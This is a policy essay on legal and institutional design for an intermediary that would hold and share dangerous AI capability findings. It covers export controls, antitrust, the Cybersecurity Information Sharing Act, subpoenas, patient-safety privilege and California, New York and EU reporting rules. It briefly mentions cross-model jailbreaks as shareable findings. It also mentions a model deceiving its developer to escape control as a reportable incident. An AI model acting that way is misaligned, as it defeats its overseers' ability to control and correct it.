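The IAEA's inspectors know a great deal about Iran's nuclear sites that an enemy could use to choose targets. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reports that Eslami was responding to President Trump's threat to attack Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site. Ten days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that American and European pressure had led to repeated leaks of agency reports to Western media, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

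The agency does not appear to have replied publicly to either accusation. In June, Grossi had dismissed a different complaint, that he had failed to condemn attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, as "a political reaction". He also said there was no evidence that Iran was developing a nuclear weapon, but that inspections had been impossible for a year, according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı, İran'ın kendisine yönelttiği eleştirileri "siyasi bir tepki" olarak nitelendirdi* (2026).

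The charge about the media is plausible, since journalists often obtain IAEA reports before publication. But the agency sends the reports to member governments first, so the leaks could come from any of those governments rather than from the agency's staff. The charge that Grossi gives secrets to Iran's enemies is far more serious, and no public evidence supports it. Iran also has a motive to discredit an agency whose inspectors it does not want to readmit.

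If accused of leaking secrets, the agency would find it hard to prove its innocence, because access logs do not record conversations. An AI intermediary could make such accusations easier to check by giving each government a slightly different copy of every confidential report, so that a leaked copy would point to the government that received it.

### What the international AI proposals would share

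The closest proposal to an international holder of AI findings is a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators, which Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues suggested in October 2023 in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The consortium would coordinate tests and the response to dangerous results, so it would have to receive at least some findings. But developers would belong to the body that judged their models, which creates the same risk of capture as an industry standards authority.

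Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a member. The network's founding statement said that members might share the results of their own tests "as appropriate", which left the choice to each of them. An early joint exercise was useful practice in comparing methods, but it tested a version of Meta's Llama that anyone could download, so no one had to trust a foreign institute with a secret.

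The signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). An alert about an incident may also come too late, since a dangerous capability finding is most useful before anybody has misused the model.

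Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use it to reach more of the important states, since its members include the United States, China and Russia. The Manchester Compact, which Britain proposed on November 30, would cover independent checks and the disclosure of both risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). "Risks" could include capability findings. It is not yet clear who would receive the disclosures, or whether a government could withhold whatever it considered a matter of national security.

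### Whether rival states would deposit their findings

The OPCW's members have all promised to give up chemical weapons, so a declaration mostly helps a state show that it has kept its promise. No comparable promise covers AI, and governments want to use some of the capabilities that worry them. Their willingness to share findings would probably depend on the danger involved.

| Finding | Reason to share it | Reason to keep it secret |
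|---|---|---|
| A model helps novices make a pathogen | An epidemic could reach every country | Reveals how advanced the model is |
| A jailbreak works on several countries' models | Every developer can try to block it | Intelligence agencies may want to use it |
| A model can break into banks | An attack could spread through international finance | The capability is a usable weapon |

Biological findings are the most promising to share through an intermediary, because neither the United States nor China gains if a small group anywhere can start an epidemic. Both could report which threshold a finding crossed and how serious it is, while keeping the method at home. Cyber findings are much harder to share. The United States reportedly asked for American systems to be secured before even Britain could test new models, so it is very unlikely to give China early notice of the same capabilities.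 China's rules on software flaws suggest it would be just as guarded.

A common body could encourage states to deposit findings by sharing other states' findings only with governments that contributed their own. But the country with the best models would usually discover a danger first, so it would give away more than it received. It could also hold back its most important findings with little risk of being caught, because the body would have no right to enter a data centre or test an unreleased model. The OPCW, by contrast, can send inspectors to a factory to check a declaration.

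Smaller countries have better reasons to take part. Kenya and Brazil have hospitals and banks to protect and would welcome an early warning, but they have no leading AI developers, so they would have few findings to deposit. A body that began with these countries would depend on companies or outside evaluators for information, and the American or Chinese government could forbid those sources to share their findings.

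## Laws on receiving, keeping and refusing to disclose findings

US export controls can already stop an evaluator from sending some findings to a foreign intermediary. Other laws could force an intermediary to open its files or require a developer to tell a government what it has deposited elsewhere. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, so an intermediary founded today would have to rely on protections meant for banks, hospitals and software companies.

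### Export controls and foreign experts

US export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send some countries the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, such as certain pathogens. Showing the information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

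If an American evaluator's test records include a working method for growing a controlled pathogen, the evaluator could break the law by emailing the records to an intermediary in Brazil. Showing them to a Brazilian biologist who works in California on a temporary visa could also be illegal. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. If the department requires a licence for a particular model, as it did for Fable 5, even rerunning the tests could be illegal for an intermediary's foreign staff.

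Export controls are looser for information meant for the public. A researcher can usually send a manuscript to a foreign journal for publication without a licence. Sending the same manuscript to a foreign intermediary that promised to keep it secret might require one, even though secrecy makes the transfer much safer.

Hersman warns that the risk of civil and criminal penalties makes it safer for a company to stay silent. This argument is strong for the evidence and method behind a finding, but weaker for the finding's threshold and seriousness. A statement that a model tripled novices' success at a biological task contains almost nothing that would help anyone produce a pathogen, and an evaluator could probably send such a statement abroad without a licence.

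Encryption partly solves the problem for the rest. The Commerce Department generally does not treat sending an encrypted file as an export if only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and nobody stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. A foreign intermediary could therefore hold an encrypted file while the depositor kept the key. Giving foreign trustees the means to decrypt it would again raise the question of whether an export license is needed.

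The Commerce Department's controls on hacking technology exempt reports of a software flaw to people who will fix it or coordinate the repair. That wording does not cover a dangerous AI capability that nobody can fix, but the department could write a similar exemption for capability findings, which an AI intermediary would need.

### Nuclear secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. An evaluator could therefore produce a classified finding without having seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used the Act to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb for six months, and dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

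Passing on such a finding can be a crime if the sender has reason to believe doing so will harm the United States or help another country. An intermediary whose staff lacked security clearances could not safely accept the finding, so the evaluator should take it directly to the Energy Department, which has the experts and the legal authority to hold it. The intermediary could still keep a dated receipt for the report.

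### When developers may compare findings

Competition law allows rivals to share safety information but restricts what else they may discuss or agree to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers could probably tell each other lawfully that their models had crossed a biological risk threshold, but if they also compared launch dates and agreed to delay them, a court might treat this as an agreement to keep products off the market.

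A good safety reason might not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to delay their models. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who want to delay their models together would be much safer legally if a law or government order supported the delay.

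In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause legal trouble. Hersman cites this as a precedent and suggests combining anonymised data inside a separate body so that companies do not exchange it directly. Competition law therefore gives developers a reason to use an intermediary, provided the intermediary removes prices, customers and launch dates before passing anything on and each developer decides for itself how to respond.

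### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main US law protecting companies that share security information is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

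Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it also limits officials' contacts with social media companies. The head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that existing members had not changed their habits much. However, the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and an AI intermediary would be new. If the Act lapsed, information that companies had already shared under it would remain protected.

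The Act gives companies strong protection where it applies. Under the U.S. Code, courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" in the way the Act allows. Shared indicators are exempt from freedom of information requests, and sharing them is exempt from competition law. Agencies may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, with an exception for rules on cybersecurity.

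Whether an AI finding qualifies depends on what counts as a cyber threat indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) include software vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. But security controls protect information systems or the data in them, so the Act fits some AI findings much better than others.

| What the report describes | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
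| A flaw that a model found in a bank's software | Yes | The definition includes security vulnerabilities |
| A jailbreak that defeats a model's filters | Arguable | The filters are controls, but they may protect the public rather than a computer system |
| A model's general ability to break into banks | Doubtful | The report identifies no particular flaw or attack |
| A model's ability to help novices make a pathogen | Almost certainly not | The danger is to people, not to computers |

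The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) confirms that the Act does not specifically address AI. The head of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to update them. He was talking about cybersecurity, and the definitions cannot reasonably be read to cover an ordinary biological finding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned in 2024 that companies would report too little if they feared that some reports fell outside the legal protections, a fear that would be justified for biological findings.

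A finder also cannot use the Act to inform only civilian agencies. The U.S. Code forbids the president from making the Defense Department or the NSA the official entry point for reports, but reports that enter through Homeland Security must quickly reach other listed agencies, including the Defense Department. Officials may use the reports to respond to a specific threat of death or a weapon of mass destruction, and to prosecute crimes such as computer fraud and espionage.

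Companies that doubt whether the Act covers them can write confidentiality into a contract, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests for participants in Gold Eagle. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not stop an injured customer from suing or a court from ordering disclosure.

### Orders to open the files

Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. If the hospital's lawyers learn that the developer had deposited a finding with an intermediary two months earlier, they can subpoena the intermediary for the file. Grand juries, congressional committees and many regulators can also issue subpoenas, and the FBI used one to get the Tor researchers' data.

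The intermediary could ask the judge to narrow the subpoena or to let only the lawyers and their experts read the file. Judges often agree to such limits for trade secrets. In criminal cases, federal law allows a summary to replace a classified document. Dangerous biological instructions are often unclassified, so protecting them would depend on the judge understanding the danger and on everyone in the case obeying the order.

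National-security orders are harder to contest because the recipient may have to keep them secret. A national security letter lets the FBI get certain customer records from communications companies and banks without a judge's approval. The FBI could not use one to read a finding, but it might learn who had been in contact with the intermediary. To get the finding itself, the government could use a search warrant or an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The intermediary might be unable to tell the depositor that the government had obtained its file.

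Freedom of information laws mainly affect public bodies, so a private intermediary would usually fall outside them. A government agency that received a copy of a finding would need an exemption to withhold it. US law has exemptions for classified material and confidential business information. Whether these laws apply also depends on who hosts the intermediary. American state universities must answer requests under state public records laws, and British universities must do so under the Freedom of Information Act, but a private American university such as Carnegie Mellon generally does not have to.

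### Choosing a country

Moving the files abroad changes which courts can demand them, but rarely prevents courts from obtaining them. Under a 2018 law, US authorities with a valid order can make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. A Swiss intermediary that stored readable files with an American cloud company would therefore gain little legal protection from being Swiss. British police can obtain an order requiring a person to decrypt files or surrender a key, and refusal can lead to prison. A British trustee could therefore have to give up their share of a divided key.

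Switzerland's criminal code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, so foreign investigators normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help. This slows a foreign order and lets a Swiss authority examine it, but it does not protect the files from Swiss courts.

International organisations can get much stronger protection, because their member states usually agree that nobody may search their archives. A private body can get similar treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross is an association under Swiss law, but many governments have given it legal immunities, and the rules of the International Criminal Court protect its confidential information from disclosure. Without that confidentiality, governments and armed groups might stop letting its delegates visit prisoners.

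An intermediary for AI findings would struggle to win the same privileges. The Red Cross had worked in wars for more than a century before the court existed, and governments want it to visit their own captured soldiers. They have less reason to give a new organisation immunity for files that their intelligence agencies would like to read.

### How the law protects hospital error reports

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 because doctors and nurses feared that honest accounts of their mistakes would become evidence against them. The Act creates a legal privilege, a right to withhold a document even when a court would otherwise order its release. Aviation's reporting system protects pilots mainly by removing their names and limiting punishment.

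Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The hospital records the dose in the patient's chart. It also writes an analysis of how the mistake happened and sends it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports from several hospitals and looks for common causes. The Act calls the analysis "patient safety work product". If the patient sues, the hospital and the patient safety organisation can generally both refuse to hand over the analysis. The privilege applies in state and federal courts and blocks freedom of information requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a fine.

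The patient can still get the chart, question the nurse and hire an expert to reconstruct the mistake. Sending a copy of the chart to the patient safety organisation does not make the original privileged. A criminal court can obtain the analysis if a judge reads it in private and decides that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act also sets rules on the recipient's independence. A health insurer cannot be a patient safety organisation, and each organisation must have contracts with more than one health care provider. These rules prevent an insurer from using safety research as a pretext for collecting admissions of error, but they still allow hospitals to pay the organisation that reads their reports.

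Courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers documents that serve two purposes. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold an incident report that state regulations required it to create. It softened this position in 2016 by letting hospitals protect other material once they had met their state duties. In 2017 Florida's highest court ruled that hospitals had to give patients records of medical errors that state law required them to keep. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that a document could remain privileged even if a hospital also used it for other purposes.

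A similar privilege for AI would protect an intermediary's analysis of a finding, but not the developer's test logs or managers' emails about whether to launch. This division is reasonable because someone harmed by the model could still prove what the company knew, while the intermediary's experts could write frankly about how serious the danger was. The disputes in Kentucky and Florida would probably recur, however, because AI developers also have to create some safety records by law.

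### What developers must report to governments

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote mostly along the lines of SB 53, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act.

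| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
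| What developers disclose about a new model | A public summary of the risk assessment, at or before release | A similar public summary | A detailed report to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Developers may redact published documents | Officials must protect trade secrets |

The incident rules would miss most dangerous capability findings. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" mainly as an event that has already caused harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A laboratory result showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen does not qualify. The European rules on serious incidents also generally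 require actual harm.

In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, provides an online portal for these internal-use summaries and for incident reports. Members of the public can also file incident reports there.

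If an evaluator discovers a biological danger three weeks before launch, none of these laws clearly requires the developer to warn a health agency before release. California lets the developer wait until launch day to publish its summary. Under the European code, the AI Office receives much more detail, including evaluation results, but it may also have to wait until launch. An intermediary could pass on the finding during those three weeks.

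California officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027 the state will also publish anonymised information about incidents each year. Only the attorney general can enforce the California law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). For a company earning billions, that may cost less than a delayed launch. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

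Depositing a finding with an intermediary would not remove any of these duties. The laws apply to the developer, and the deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident. A contract promising a 90-day embargo could not extend California's 15-day deadline. If the intermediary discovered from its files that an incident had occurred and told the developer, the developer's deadline would start then. The AI Office can also demand documents from a developer and test its model, even if the developer has sealed findings with an intermediary.

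The intermediary could make compliance easier by preparing the reports to each government from one verified file. It would need the developer's permission in advance, and it should keep proof of what it sent and when. Otherwise the intermediary and the developer could blame each other for a missed deadline.

### The protections an intermediary would need

An intermediary would first need permission to receive dangerous information. Congress could exempt reports to approved intermediaries from export controls, as the Commerce Department does for reports of software flaws. Because this could create a legal route for weapons knowledge to leave the country, the exemption should cover only vetted staff and secure systems, and exclude nuclear weapons information. Officials could approve an intermediary's security, but a court should review any decision to withdraw approval. Otherwise, the government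 could close the intermediary whenever it disliked a report.

People who report in good faith also need protection from lawsuits. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not those who report to a private intermediary. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials and lawyers, but a dangerous capability may not break any law. Legislators could add approved intermediaries to the recipients listed in both laws. Immunity for the intermediary itself is harder to justify, because people harmed after it ignored a warning would have nobody to sue. It should be liable if it recklessly fails to pass on an urgent finding.

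A privilege against subpoenas should cover the intermediary's analysis and its correspondence with finders. Because a developer could hide evidence by depositing it, the developer's own records must remain open to courts, as a hospital's charts do. A judge should be able to read the privileged file in private when there is evidence of a serious crime. Secret national-security orders need a separate rule that requires a court to approve each order and lets the intermediary tell the depositor about it after a fixed time.

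Limits on how governments use the reports would be the most controversial protection. Like the firewall in Hersman's proposal, they could leave officials unable to withdraw a dangerous model. The law could forbid fines based on a voluntary report but still allow an emergency suspension. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that such an order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To get an extension, officials would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its suspension of Fable 5 to a judge within three days.

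Finally, the intermediary would need the right to warn defenders even if the developer objects. This would let an unelected private body damage a company's business and alarm the public, perhaps by mistake. The law could limit its warnings to the threshold and the seriousness of a finding, and require it to tell the developer at the same time. ARI proposes that the government publish an annual summary of the confidential filings it receives. An intermediary could publish a similar summary of its warnings, including how many it sent, how quickly it sent them and how many turned out to be wrong. An inspector with access to the files would have to check those figures, because the intermediary would be reporting on its own performance.
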